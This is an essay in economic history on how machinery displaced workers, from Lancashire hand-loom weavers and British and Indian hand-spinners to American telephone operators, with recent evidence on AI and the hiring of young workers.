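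By then the government had set up a Royal Commission, chaired by the economist Nassau Senior. Its assistant commissioners toured the textile districts, and two of them went abroad to compare conditions. Senior had already claimed, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), that machinery could lower the general rate of wages in only two cases, one of which he took from the economist David Ricardo. Because the claim is about wages in general, the ruin of one trade does not contradict it.

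The Commission finished its work in February 1841 without recommending a minimum wage. One commissioner, William Hickson, argued in a separate report for national education and repeal of the Corn Laws. By the year after repeal only about 53,000 hand-loom weavers were left, so cheaper bread came too late for most of those whose hardship he had studied.

The weavers' case is a limited test of political voice, because they could petition but most could not vote. A minimum wage might not have saved them, because as power looms improved, merchants could have bought mill cloth instead of paying the legal rate for handwork. But Parliament could have compensated the weavers out of the nation's gains or helped them move into other trades. It spent seven years collecting evidence and did neither, leaving them with ordinary poor relief.

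### Ricardo changes his mind

Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, became a member of Parliament in 1819 and told the Commons that year that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He retracted this claim in 1821, in a chapter called "On Machinery" that he added to the third edition of his *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

He had earlier reasoned that a machine does not destroy the money an employer used to spend on wages. If a new machine let stocking-makers produce four times as many stockings and people wanted only twice as many, some workers would lose their jobs. But the employer would still have his capital and would use it to hire people to make something else. Wages would not fall, and everyone would benefit from cheaper stockings.

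Ricardo now thought he had overlooked that building a machine can turn the fund that pays wages into equipment. He imagined a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages each year. The workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, so the capitalist gets back his £13,000 and keeps £2,000 as profit. One year he has half of them build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce necessities worth £7,500. He consumes £2,000 of the necessities as usual and has £5,500 left to pay wages.

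| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and tools | £7,000 | £7,000 |
| Machine | none | £7,500 |
| Fund for wages | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Total capital | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Yearly profit | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The capitalist is no poorer, and if the machine maintains his profit, he has no reason to mind that total output has halved. The workers do have reason to mind, because their employment depends on total output, and more than half of them are no longer needed. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was not based on "prejudice and error". He gave a similar example of a farmer who replaces fifty men with horses and feeds the horses on what the men used to eat.

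The chapter is less gloomy than the example. If the machine raises output enough, Ricardo wrote, everyone gains. Cheaper goods let capitalists save more, and they can use the savings to hire people. He had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but he thought real ones arrive gradually and are mostly paid for with new savings rather than money already going to wages. He also warned that a country which discouraged machinery would drive capital abroad, where it would employ none of that country's workers.

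The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two co-authors read Ricardo more mildly, as saying that higher productivity would lead to more saving and eventually to more demand for labour. Ricardo's text supports them, and he expected the new savings to make up the loss "soon". Such a recovery would have been little help to someone who had taken up weaving in 1806. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on Ricardo's retraction and suspect that the weavers prompted it, since he sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief while their pay was collapsing. This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Ricardo's chapter does not discuss the weavers, and its example concerns lost jobs rather than falling pay. He had also read a similar argument by John Barton in 1817, though he rejected it at the time.

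In a private letter of June 1821, Ricardo went further, writing that if machinery could do all the work that people did, "there would be no demand for labor". He did not expect machinery to become that capable. His advice against discouraging it relied on machines needing people to build and run them, and AI might remove that need. Acemoglu and Johnson, who also draw the comparison with AI, are less worried about full replacement than about how firms choose to use the technology. They think workers could share the gains if firms use AI to create new tasks for people, but would probably lose out if firms use it mainly for automation and surveillance.

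### The hand-spinners

Economists of Ricardo's day had a reason to expect machinery to do little harm. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond noted in 1919 that riots against spinning machines stopped after 1779, and thought they stopped because growing trade soon gave work to anyone the machines displaced. Acemoglu and Johnson also consider the mechanisation of spinning fairly benign, because it created so much work in weaving.

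This is true of the cotton districts at best. *Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) points out that women and children all over Britain spun wool, flax and cotton at home, fitting the work around the harvest and household tasks. The new mills were in a few districts, often far from these homes, and the boom in weaving mainly helped men in the north. A woman who spun wool in an East Anglian village could not easily take up mill work or weaving.

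Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the population, worked as hand-spinners around 1770. That is almost three times the number of hand-loom weavers at their peak. In 1851 less than 1 per cent of the population held the factory jobs that had replaced hand spinning, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

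No unemployment statistics exist for the period, so Schneider used what observers wrote about the work available to women. Of 1,563 parishes that answered an official survey on poor relief in 1834, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 per cent reported none. He compared places that appear both in this survey and in the travel accounts of Arthur Young, an agricultural writer, from around 1770. Women were spinning in more than 40 per cent of these places in Young's time, and in none of them by the 1830s. Half of the places had little or irregular work for women in the 1834 survey, compared with only one place in Young's accounts.

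Farms growing grain also needed fewer women by then, so spinning machines were not the only cause. But several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked about it. There is strong evidence that many women lost work and did not find enough to replace it, though nobody can say how many.

The spinners' unemployment was easy to overlook because few of them had just one job to lose. A woman who stopped spinning became a dependent wife or daughter rather than an unemployed spinner. Humphries and Schneider argue that this helped create families that relied on a man's wage before most men earned enough to support a family. Many of these families turned to poor relief.

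Allen accepts much of this, although he has argued with Humphries and Schneider for years about the spinners' wages. In *Spinning their Wheels*, Allen (2018) calls the spinners the first case of mass technological unemployment and blames the loss of their earnings for much rural poverty. The dispute is about whether high wages led people to invent spinning machines, as Allen thinks. He objects that Humphries and Schneider took much of their output data from charity schemes and spinning schools, whose workers were unusually slow, and that they don't know how many hours most of the others worked. His estimates start from a "sturdy, hardworking" woman who spun a pound of yarn a day for 8 pence, and he assumes that a typical spinner worked 40 per cent of full time. Humphries and Schneider reply that nobody knows how many spinners fitted that description. Both sides agree that the machines put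 a great many women out of work.

### Counting an occupation

An occupation is a kind of work together with the people doing it at the time, and the work and the people can fare very differently. If every weaver of 1806 had moved to a better-paid trade the following year, hand-loom weaving would have disappeared and the weavers would have done well. Instead, the number of hand-loom weavers held up through the 1820s while the weavers went hungry. Spinning was hardly an occupation in this sense, since most spinners also did other work, so its loss left little trace in records of people's occupations.

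The number of weavers eventually fell, by more than 170,000 between 1833 and 1850, but even this fall is hard to interpret. Some weavers found better work, some went into the mills on worse terms than they had once had, and some died poor. Young people also stopped entering the trade, which would have reduced the total even if no weaver had left for other work. Separating these outcomes requires following individual workers, as researchers have since done for American telephone operators.

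## Telephone operators and the women who came after them

In the early twentieth century, an American who picked up the telephone usually reached an operator, who connected the call by plugging a wire into the right socket on a switchboard. In 1920 American telephone companies employed about 135,000 operators. More than two-thirds were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the largest employer in the country.

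Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied what happened when AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches. Callers now turned a dial, and each turn sent electrical pulses down the line that moved a series of switches at the exchange to complete the connection. AT&T began adopting the system around 1919, and by 1940 about 60 per cent of its telephones had dials.

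The total number of telephone operators doesn't show most of the change in the occupation. The telephone industry had 182,000 operators in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. That was still more than in 1920, because the network was growing and operators continued to handle long-distance and information calls. Companies kept experienced women for this work and hired few beginners. By 1940, young, white, American-born women made up only 28 per cent of operators.

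### One city at a time

Each exchange took two or three years to prepare, but the switch to dial, called a *cutover*, took a few minutes. Similar cities had their cutovers years apart. Lawrence, a mill town in Massachusetts, switched to dial in December 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, switched in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross collected these dates from AT&T's archives and from more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers.

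AT&T seems to have adopted dial because manual switching became more cumbersome and expensive as a network grew, since every new subscriber added possible connections to all the others. A city's population explained whether and when it got dial far better than anything about its workers did. The adoption dates would be a poor guide to dial's effects if AT&T had instead chosen cities where women could easily find other work.

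To study entrants, Feigenbaum and Gross used the censuses of 1910 to 1940 for 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920. Of these, 261 had a cutover by 1940. They measured how work among white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 changed after a cutover, and subtracted the change over the same years in cities of similar size that still had manual exchanges. Each census includes a different set of young women. A 20-year-old in the 1930 census had been 10 at the previous one, so the cutover meant she never had the chance to become an operator.

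The number of young operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent, which eliminated nearly 2 per cent of all jobs held by young women. Because up to 40 per cent of operators left in a year, the lost jobs might otherwise have employed 10 to 15 per cent of a cohort at some point.

Yet the share of young women in work did not fall. It rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, from a base of about 40 per cent. But the margin of error is about 0.8 points either way, and the lost operator jobs amounted to only 0.66 points, so this figure alone can't quite rule out the possibility that the jobs were not replaced. The growth of other occupations is better evidence that young women found other work.

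| Occupation | Change in its share of young working women after a cutover |
|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 points |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 |
| Sales clerks | +0.08 |
| Office machine operators | +0.05 |
| Other office clerks | −0.26 |

(The figures for sales clerks and other office clerks are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.)

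Secretarial work paid about as much as the switchboard, but restaurant work, which grew more, paid less. The shift towards restaurants was strongest among women aged 16 to 20. The entrants therefore found work, though some probably ended up in worse jobs than they would have had a few years earlier.

Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new work for young women once the telephone company stopped hiring so many of them. Most of the extra secretarial jobs appeared in local industries that had not employed such workers before. A doctor who could never compete with AT&T for staff might now hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. They found no sign that wages fell, but the census did not record wages until 1940, and they could have missed a change of up to 10 per cent.

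The recovery also depended on the local economy. In the cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, cutovers reduced young women's employment. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940, so the entrants in this study belonged to a group with more choice of work than many other women had. Feigenbaum and Gross looked for signs that these entrants had pushed other people out of secretarial and restaurant jobs, and found none.

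### Following the operators themselves

Historians have rarely followed individual women from one census to the next, because most women changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this problem with FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census and marriage records to their ancestors. They traced about 27,000 operators, either from 1920 to 1930 or from 1930 to 1940.

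They then compared each operator with other working women in her neighbourhood of similar age and background and the same marital status. This shows how much of her later life was typical of women like her. Removing that part leaves the difference between operators whose city had a cutover and those whose city did not.

Ten years later, women who had been operators in cities that switched to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to still be in the job, about a third below the rate expected without the switch. They were about 4 points less likely to be working at all. This employment gap was about 7 points for women who had been over 25 at the start, and smaller and less certain for younger operators.

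Those still working were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than the occupations of operators in cities without a cutover. They were also 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Because earlier censuses did not ask about wages, Feigenbaum and Gross gave each woman the median pay of her occupation in 1940. A woman who became a badly paid secretary was therefore counted as earning the median for secretaries, so the true loss of pay may have been larger.

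These effects may look small for a machine that did away with most of the local work, because many operators would soon have left anyway. Only about 41 per cent of the women in the whole sample, operators and neighbours together, were working ten years later. An 18-year-old who planned to stop working when she married lost a few years' wages at most, whereas an operator of 35 may have lost one of the few careers open to her.

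A government survey published in 1933 covered 78 women in two cities who had lost their jobs at the switchboard. A year after losing them, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs elsewhere, including in shops, offices, factories and restaurants. The other 27 were in neither group. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time and then earned less.

The two halves of the study support different answers about who adapted. The cities adapted within a few years if we count young women as a group, but many of the women who were at the switchboard on the day of the cutover had not recovered a decade later.

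### A slower decline in Sweden

An exchange could change over in minutes, but most occupations shrink over decades. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) adds up the total earnings from 1986 to 2013 of Swedish workers who were 25 to 36 in 1985.

To find out which occupations had declined, they compared old and new editions of a US government handbook of occupations. They counted an occupation as declining if American employment in it fell by more than a quarter between 1984 and 2016, then matched these occupations to Swedish ones. The American categories separated typists, whose numbers collapsed, from secretaries, whose numbers grew, which later Swedish records did not do. About 13 per cent of Swedish employees in 1985 worked in an occupation that later declined, among them typists, machine fitters and office telephone operators.

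Workers in declining occupations earned about 5 per cent less over the 28 years than other workers of the same age, sex and education who had earned similar amounts in 1985. They also spent about six months less in work. When Edin and colleagues compared them only with people in similar jobs and industries, the gaps shrank to about 2 per cent in earnings and about two months in work. Men's scores on aptitude tests taken at conscription suggest that the gaps did not arise because less able people had chosen the declining jobs.

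Workers who had been in the lowest-paid third of their occupation in 1985 lost more than the average, at 8 to 11 per cent of their earnings. If changing jobs cost nothing, the best typist in an office would be expected to lose more than the worst by becoming a cashier, because she would give up a skill that might be worth nothing at a till. Edin and colleagues infer that changing jobs costs weaker workers more, perhaps because they take longer to find a new one. Extra unemployment and retraining accounted for nearly half of the lost time in work.

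One likely reason the Swedish losses were fairly modest is that shrinking occupations had time to lose many of their workers through ordinary departures. By 2013, more than 70 per cent of the whole sample had left their 1985 occupation or stopped working. Sweden's strong unions and heavy spending on retraining may also have helped, although an earlier study by the same team, using less precise data, found similar average losses in the United States.

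### What a comparison between groups leaves out

Both studies measure a difference between people whom a change reached directly and people whom it did not. Economists compare groups this way to remove the effects of other events, such as a recession that cuts everyone's pay by a tenth. But the comparison also removes any effect that the technology itself has on both groups.

Suppose typists and gardeners would each earn 100 a week if nobody invented the word processor. Here are three ways things might go once somebody does.

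| | Typists earn | Gardeners earn | Gap | True effect on typists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only typists lose | 95 | 100 | 5 | −5 |
| Everyone loses | 80 | 85 | 5 | −20 |
| Everyone gains | 105 | 110 | 5 | +5 |

An economist who sees only the earnings after the invention finds a gap of 5 in every row. In the second row, displaced typists might have taken up gardening and driven down gardeners' pay. In the third, offices might have become so productive that their owners spent more on gardens and on everything else. The gap shows that typists did worse than gardeners, but not whether typists lost 20 or gained 5, or how the invention affected the town as a whole.

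Edin and colleagues explicitly assume that other workers did not lose on average, and so treat their figure of 2 to 5 per cent as the most that workers in declining occupations lost. They support this assumption by pointing out that Swedish wages rose over the period for every combination of age, sex and education they examined. That is reasonable, but rising wages show only that people became better off than they had been. They might have gained more under a different pattern of technical change.

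The same limit applies to the comparison of cities with and without dial telephones. If operators who lost their jobs moved to a city with a manual exchange and competed for work there, the comparison would understate the harm. Older operators did move more often after a cutover. But the switchboard supplied only a few per cent of young women's jobs, and the dial made little difference to business outside the telephone industry. Feigenbaum and Gross calculate that it saved less than an hour and a half a year for each business telephone. Any effects the comparison leaves out are therefore probably small.

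When a technology spreads through much of the economy at once, comparing affected workers with unaffected ones could miss more of the technology's effect than it measures. If AI could replace workers in nearly every occupation, no unaffected group would remain for comparison.

### Young workers and AI

So far, the clearest American evidence on AI and jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers used published ratings to rank occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or help with, then divided the occupations into fifths.

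Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. If both groups started at 100, the first ended at about 89, which is 19 per cent below the second's 110. The gap was 15 per cent in the data to July 2025.

Experienced workers in the exposed occupations show no comparable gap. Firms mostly kept the people they had and hired fewer beginners. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and employment held steady or grew where they use it more as an aid to their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may substitute for the knowledge people learn from books and courses, while experienced staff also have know-how that nobody has written down.

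This would reverse the pattern at the telephone exchange, where incumbents over 25 suffered the most lasting harm. But the 19 per cent gap measures young people's jobs in the affected occupations, while the telephone study's finding that young women's employment held up covers jobs in all occupations. The comparable telephone result is the 50 to 80 per cent fall in the number of young operators.

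The gap can also be large when few people are out of work. If 100 young people would have worked in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, but ten of the first group take other jobs instead, the totals become 90 and 110. Employment in exposed jobs is then 18 per cent lower than in the others, though everyone has a job. Such shifts may explain part of the real gap, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll data fell by only about 2 per cent. The young still fell behind, because employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 per cent among those aged 35 to 40.

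Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that AI may not have caused the gap. One rival explanation is remote work. Most jobs that a language model can help with are done at a computer, and many of those can be done from home. Beginners learn much of a job by sitting near people who know it, so a firm whose staff work from home may see less reason to hire beginners. The gap persists after controls for remote work, including data by occupation from Lambert and Schindler. Remote work also would not obviously explain why the losses are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. This evidence weakens the remote-work explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the jobs exposed to AI overlap so much with those that can be done from home.

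Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for how much schooling each occupation requires. Employers may have cut back on recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be affecting graduates in particular because it is good at what they were taught, and adjusting for schooling would then hide a real effect. The exposed and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which counts against high rates as the explanation. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

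If AI is at least part of the cause, today's entrants could still do as well as the young women who missed out on switchboard jobs, provided other employers want them. But many of those women found office work, which AI can now partly do. The payroll data include too few restaurants and shops, the other main alternative, and cover only firms that stayed in the sample throughout. They can't show whether a 23-year-old whom no software company hired in 2025 is waiting tables, studying for another degree or looking for work.

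## Indian spinners and weavers under British rule

The machines that displaced hand-loom weavers in Lancashire also displaced spinners and weavers in India. The Lancashire weavers at least lived under the same Parliament as the mill owners who replaced them, but the Indian workers had no vote in Britain and no government of their own that could set duties on British cloth.

In 1700 India was the world's leading exporter of cotton cloth. Women spun yarn in villages across the subcontinent. Weavers, who usually inherited the trade within a caste, made coarse cloth for local buyers and fine cloth for merchants. European companies bought much of the fine cloth at the coast. The East India Company, a private firm with a monopoly of Britain's trade with Asia, became the largest buyer. It took control of Bengal after a battle in 1757, and a century later it governed most of India, directly or through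 local princes. The British Crown replaced it in 1858.

The cloth trade between India and Britain reversed during the nineteenth century. Bengal sent Britain 787,000 pieces of cotton cloth a year in the 1790s and 6,000 a year in the 1830s. By 1880 British mills supplied more than half of the cotton cloth that Indians used. Historians call the loss of Indian industry *deindustrialization* and still disagree about how large it was and how much of it to blame on British rule.

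### How Lancashire undercut India

*Lancashire, India, and shifting competitive advantage in cotton textiles, 1700–1850* (Broadberry and Gupta, 2009) explains the reversal by comparing costs. An earlier version, *Cotton Textiles And The Great Divergence*, calculates the labour cost per piece of cloth as the wage divided by the number of pieces a worker makes. A country with high wages can therefore still sell cheaply if its workers produce enough.

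| Britain relative to India | 1770 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 6.0 times | 5.2 times |
| Output per worker | 2.5 times | 16.3 times |
| Labour cost per piece | 2.4 times | 0.32 times |

The output figure for 1770 comes from the number of men at each loom, which was one in Lancashire and two or three in India. For 1820, Broadberry and Gupta multiplied it by 6.5, because the real price of British cotton exports had fallen by that factor, and assumed that Indian methods had not changed. This estimate is indirect, since prices can fall for reasons other than rising productivity. But even if British productivity had risen only half as much, British labour would still have been cheaper per piece.

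High wages gave British producers a reason to look for machines, since they could never have made money by copying Indian methods. Expensive raw cotton then delayed their success. In 1792–93 cotton cost 24 pence a pound in Britain and 5 pence in Bengal. By 1822–23 it cost 8 pence in Britain and about 6 pence in Bengal, largely because of the cotton that enslaved people grew in America.

British cloth displaced Indian cloth in Britain first, and in Africa and the Americas after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815. Freight costs protected Indian producers in India for longer. Britain supplied about 4 per cent of India's cotton cloth in the early 1830s, 35 per cent in the late 1850s and 58 per cent in 1880–81. These shares come from a Victorian writer who assumed that every Indian used two and a half pounds of cotton a year, so only the rise is certain.

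### War and drought

Clingingsmith and Williamson (2008), in *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th Century India*, argue that India's textile industry was already declining before British factories became so productive. The Mughal Empire, which had ruled most of the subcontinent, broke up in the eighteenth century, and droughts became more common. War and drought raised the price of grain. Weavers lived so close to subsistence that their money wages had to rise with the price of food, but foreign buyers would not pay more for cloth. They attribute much of the decline until about 1810 to these local troubles, and most of it afterwards to British productivity.

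In Broadberry and Gupta's figures, Indian earnings rose from 1 shilling and 6 pence a week around 1770 to 2 shillings around 1790. But even if they had stayed at 1 shilling and 6 pence, British labour would have cost only 42 per cent as much per piece as Indian labour in 1820, instead of 32 per cent. War and drought could have hastened the loss of foreign markets, but India would have lost them anyway.

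Some evidence still suggests that local causes mattered. Williamson (2008), in *Globalization and the Great Divergence*, finds that world prices moved against industry less in India than in other poor regions, yet Indian industry declined as much. The historian Tirthankar Roy says he has not seen enough evidence to decide.

### The Company and the tariff

Before 1757, a Bengali weaver who disliked one merchant's price could often sell to another. The East India Company then used its new political power to make this harder. According to NCERT, which publishes India's national school textbooks, Company agents gave weavers loans and then required them to sell only to the Company. Broadberry and Gupta note that after 1760 the Company sometimes offered too little to cover the weavers' costs, so it received less cloth than it ordered.

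The East India Company's low buying prices made many weavers poorer, but they kept Indian cloth cheap, so they can't explain why customers switched to Lancashire cloth. The Company also profited from selling Indian cloth and did not want that trade to collapse. Conquest harmed the makers of the finest muslins more directly, because the British took the revenues of Indian courts that bought these muslins.

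The other main criticism of colonial policy concerns British tariffs. After wool and linen producers complained, Parliament banned printed Indian cottons in 1701 and most plain ones in 1721, except for re-export. It repealed the ban in 1774. Broadberry and Gupta think the ban had little net effect, because smugglers evaded it and it did nothing to help British cloth abroad.

Britain imposed high duties on Indian cotton goods during the Napoleonic Wars. H. H. Wilson, a nineteenth-century historian of India, put them at 70 to 80 per cent in 1813 and claimed that without them the mills of Manchester would have stopped at the outset. He accused British manufacturers of using "the arm of political injustice" to strangle a competitor. The trade figures don't support his claim about the mills. By 1804–06 Britain was exporting £16.3 million of cotton goods a year and importing only £0.8 million from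 India. Lancashire also came to outsell India in West Africa, where British import duties did not apply.

Taxes within India are harder to defend. Lord Ellenborough, who had supervised Indian affairs in the British cabinet, complained in 1835 that British cottons entered India at a duty of 2.5 per cent, while internal duties on Indian cloth, charged at successive stages of production, could total 17.5 per cent. Bengal abolished its internal duties the following year. Cloth that villagers made and sold locally probably escaped most of these duties, but Indian cloth sent to distant markets within India was at a disadvantage against British cloth.

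### How much industry India lost

In 1976 the economist Amiya Bagchi published the best-known estimate of industrial decline in a single region. He compared Francis Buchanan's survey of the Bihar districts along the Ganges, made for the East India Company between 1809 and 1813, with the 1901 census. He found that the share of people living on industry had fallen from 18.6 to 8.5 per cent.

The two sources counted people differently. Most of Buchanan's industrial workers were women who spun for part of the day, whereas the census recorded each person's main occupation. If ten women each spin for two hours a day, a headcount gives ten spinners, though two people working full time could do the same work. Bagchi also had to guess how many people a spinner's earnings supported. Marika Vicziany argued in 1979 that Buchanan's figures were too unreliable for the comparison, and a later study of Bengal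 found smaller losses than earlier work had implied. But an overcount would not mean that the women lost nothing, since a part-time income can matter a great deal to a poor family.

Paul Bairoch's *International Industrialization Levels from 1750 to 1980* (1982) covers the whole subcontinent. The last column below is India's share multiplied by Bairoch's estimate of total world output.

| Year | India's share of world manufacturing | Britain's share | India's output (1750 = 100) |
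|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 24.5% | 1.9% | 100 |
| 1800 | 19.7% | 4.3% | 93 |
| 1830 | 17.6% | 9.5% | 104 |
| 1860 | 8.6% | 19.9% | 62 |
| 1880 | 2.8% | 22.9% | 29 |
| 1900 | 1.7% | 18.5% | 30 |

On Bairoch's figures, India's industrial output fell by about 70 per cent, nearly all of it between 1830 and 1880. Its share of world industrial output fell further, from 24.5 to 1.7 per cent, because industry grew elsewhere. People often misread the fall in share as a loss of more than nine-tenths of India's industry. The early figures are very uncertain, because nobody recorded India's output in 1750 and Bairoch had to infer it from assumptions about how much people consumed.

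Roy (2011), in *Consumption of Cotton Cloth in India, 1795-1940*, estimates cloth production from the supply of raw cotton. He multiplies the area under cotton by the yield, subtracts exports and waste, allows for trade in yarn, and converts the remainder into cloth. He criticises an earlier estimate by Amalendu Guha for assuming an improbably large area under cotton in 1850, which made the later decline look too steep. Roy's method also relies on guesses, and he raises the official figure for the area under cotton in 1860 from 3.4 million acres to 5 million because the returns for two provinces look far too low.

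A later version of Roy's series, which Hai (2022) reproduces, shows hand-loom output falling from more than 1,000 million square yards a year to about 650 million, a loss of between a third and a half, depending on the starting year. This decline is serious, but much smaller than Bairoch's figures for industry as a whole suggest. The series leaves out the spinners, who lost far more.

### Why weavers outlasted spinners

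Roy accepts that Indian crafts declined, but he objects to the older claim that British goods destroyed them, because hand weavers survived. Nagar (2026), in *Why Was India Able to Beat Britain At Jute But Not Cotton*, puts the number of hand-loom weavers between the world wars at about two million. They made around a third of the cloth sold in India by length, and a larger share by value.

Cheap yarn helped the weavers. Between the early 1780s and the early 1820s, the real price of a medium-fine British yarn fell by 87 per cent, while that of calico, a plain cotton cloth, fell by 71 per cent. Suppose a piece of cloth sells for 10 rupees and the hand-spun yarn in it costs 6, leaving the weaver 4. If machine-made yarn costs only 2 and competition cuts the price of the cloth to 7, the buyer saves 3 rupees and the weaver keeps 5, but the spinner loses her customer. If mill cloth later forces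 the price down to 5, the weaver keeps only 3. Machinery helps the weaver if the cost of the yarn falls by more rupees than the price of the cloth, and harms him if it falls by fewer.

The weavers who survived mostly made things that mills did not make well, such as saris with elaborate woven borders. In 1963 the economic historian Morris D. Morris suggested that cheap factory goods left buyers with more money to spend on handmade ones. Roy (2024), in *Rewriting the history of Indian crafts and why that matters*, finds this inadequate, because nobody would pay extra for handmade cloth identical to mill cloth. His own explanation is that weavers and merchants reorganised the trade around skill and design.

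Many weavers also adopted the fly-shuttle, which lets a weaver send the shuttle across the loom by pulling a cord. John Kay had patented it in England in 1733. Roy (2002), in *Acceptance of innovations in early twentieth century Indian weaving*, argues that such changes in tools were part of a wider shift in markets and business organisation, though weavers in some places and groups changed much less than others. Output per worker in hand-made textiles rose in the first half of the twentieth century, and wages seem to have risen with it.

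This is good evidence that hand weaving adapted, but weaker evidence about whether the weavers of 1820 did. A study of prosperous workshops in 1930 can't include weavers who had gone back to farm work or whose grandchildren never learned the trade.

Spinners had no comparable niche, because most buyers wanted yarn that was cheap and even. James Taylor, a British doctor, reported from Dhaka in 1840 that people there had almost entirely abandoned spinning, the "occupation in former times of almost every family in the district" (reprinted in Malkha India's *The resilient handloom*, 2013). Roy dates the general decline much later, to the spread of railways from the 1870s. Both may be right, since boats could carry English yarn to Dhaka long before trains took it inland.

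Everyone who bought cloth gained from its falling price. Roy estimates that cloth cost a fifth as much in 1900 as in 1820, in a country of well over 200 million people. He also argues that textiles employed too small a share of Indians for the lost jobs to have much effect on average living standards. Cheaper cloth may therefore have passed the compensation test, although nobody compensated the spinners, and those with no money to spend gained little from the lower price.

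India as a whole fared much worse than Britain. Nagar (2024), in *Essays in the Economic History of India*, accepts that Indian living standards stagnated from 1800 to 1980. British workers' wages stayed flat for decades before a long rise, but India had no such rise under British rule. *Trade and Industry*, from the Institute of Lifelong Learning, University of Delhi, says that handicrafts declined wherever factories spread, but that in India modern industry did not grow enough to replace them. It includes this shortfall in its definition of deindustrialization.

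### What Indians could ask for

Indian producers had even less political influence than Lancashire's weavers, who got parliamentary inquiries but no minimum wage. In September 1831, 117 cloth manufacturers and dealers in Calcutta petitioned the Privy Council's committee on trade in London. Romesh Chunder Dutt reprinted the petition in *The Economic History of India under Early British Rule* (1902). The petitioners wrote that British cloth had nearly put them out of business, and asked Britain to admit Bengal's cloth duty-free or at the rate British cloth paid in Bengal. In 1840 a parliamentary committee heard that Indian cottons still paid a 10 per cent duty in Britain, while British cottons paid 3.5 per cent in India.

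The petitioners were people of some standing in Calcutta, but a village spinner had no obvious person to petition. In 1828 the Bengali newspaper *Samachar Darpan* printed a letter signed by a "suffering spinner", a widow who said she had supported her family by spinning until English yarn arrived. She asked the spinners overseas to consider whether it was fair to send their yarn to Bengal.

Neither group of hand workers got what it wanted, so a voice in Parliament made little difference to them, but it mattered more later. British workers gradually won the vote, while British manufacturers used their influence in Parliament to shape India's tariffs. By the 1870s Indian merchants had opened steam-powered cotton mills in Bombay, and Lancashire manufacturers complained that India's 5 per cent duty on imported cloth protected these mills. The House of Commons called for the duty's repeal in 1877.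 Two years later the viceroy, Lord Lytton, overruled most of his council to remove the duty on coarse cloth, and in 1882 the government abolished the rest.

When the colonial government needed revenue again in the 1890s, it put a duty of 3.5 per cent on imported cloth. To satisfy Lancashire's manufacturers, it taxed cloth from Indian mills at the same rate, so that those mills would gain nothing from the duty. Hand-loom cloth was exempt, which gave India's hand weavers a small advantage.

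India's government gained more control over tariffs after the First World War and began to protect the mills. Nagar finds that the mills could not dominate their home market until they had this protection. But the tariffs helped some Indians at the expense of others. A duty on yarn helped Indian spinning mills and raised costs for hand weavers, while a duty on cloth helped weavers and mill owners but raised prices for everyone who bought cloth.

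The independence movement also took up the loss of textile work as a cause. Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, wrote that the history of textiles "might be considered the history of India" over the previous century. Mahatma Gandhi asked Indians to spin by hand and boycott foreign cloth, and by 1934 his spinners' association employed almost 240,000 people. India became independent in 1947, more than a century after the spinners of Dhaka had lost their work.

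### Separating machinery from policy

Machines would have ended most hand spinning whoever governed India. An Indian woman needed about 10,000 hours to clean and spin 100 pounds of coarse cotton. By 1825 the best British machines took 135 hours to spin the same weight of much finer yarn. An independent government could have kept out Lancashire's yarn, but Indian mills would then have replaced the hand spinners, as British mills had in Britain. Nagar (2024) simulated the whole Indian economy under different assumptions about trade and technology, and similarly found that technology accounted for most of the change in textile employment.

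Such a simulation depends on its model and addresses a narrow question. A spinner loses as much when a Bombay mill displaces her as when a Manchester mill does. But her daughter might get a job in Bombay, and the Bombay mill's profits could pay for another mill.

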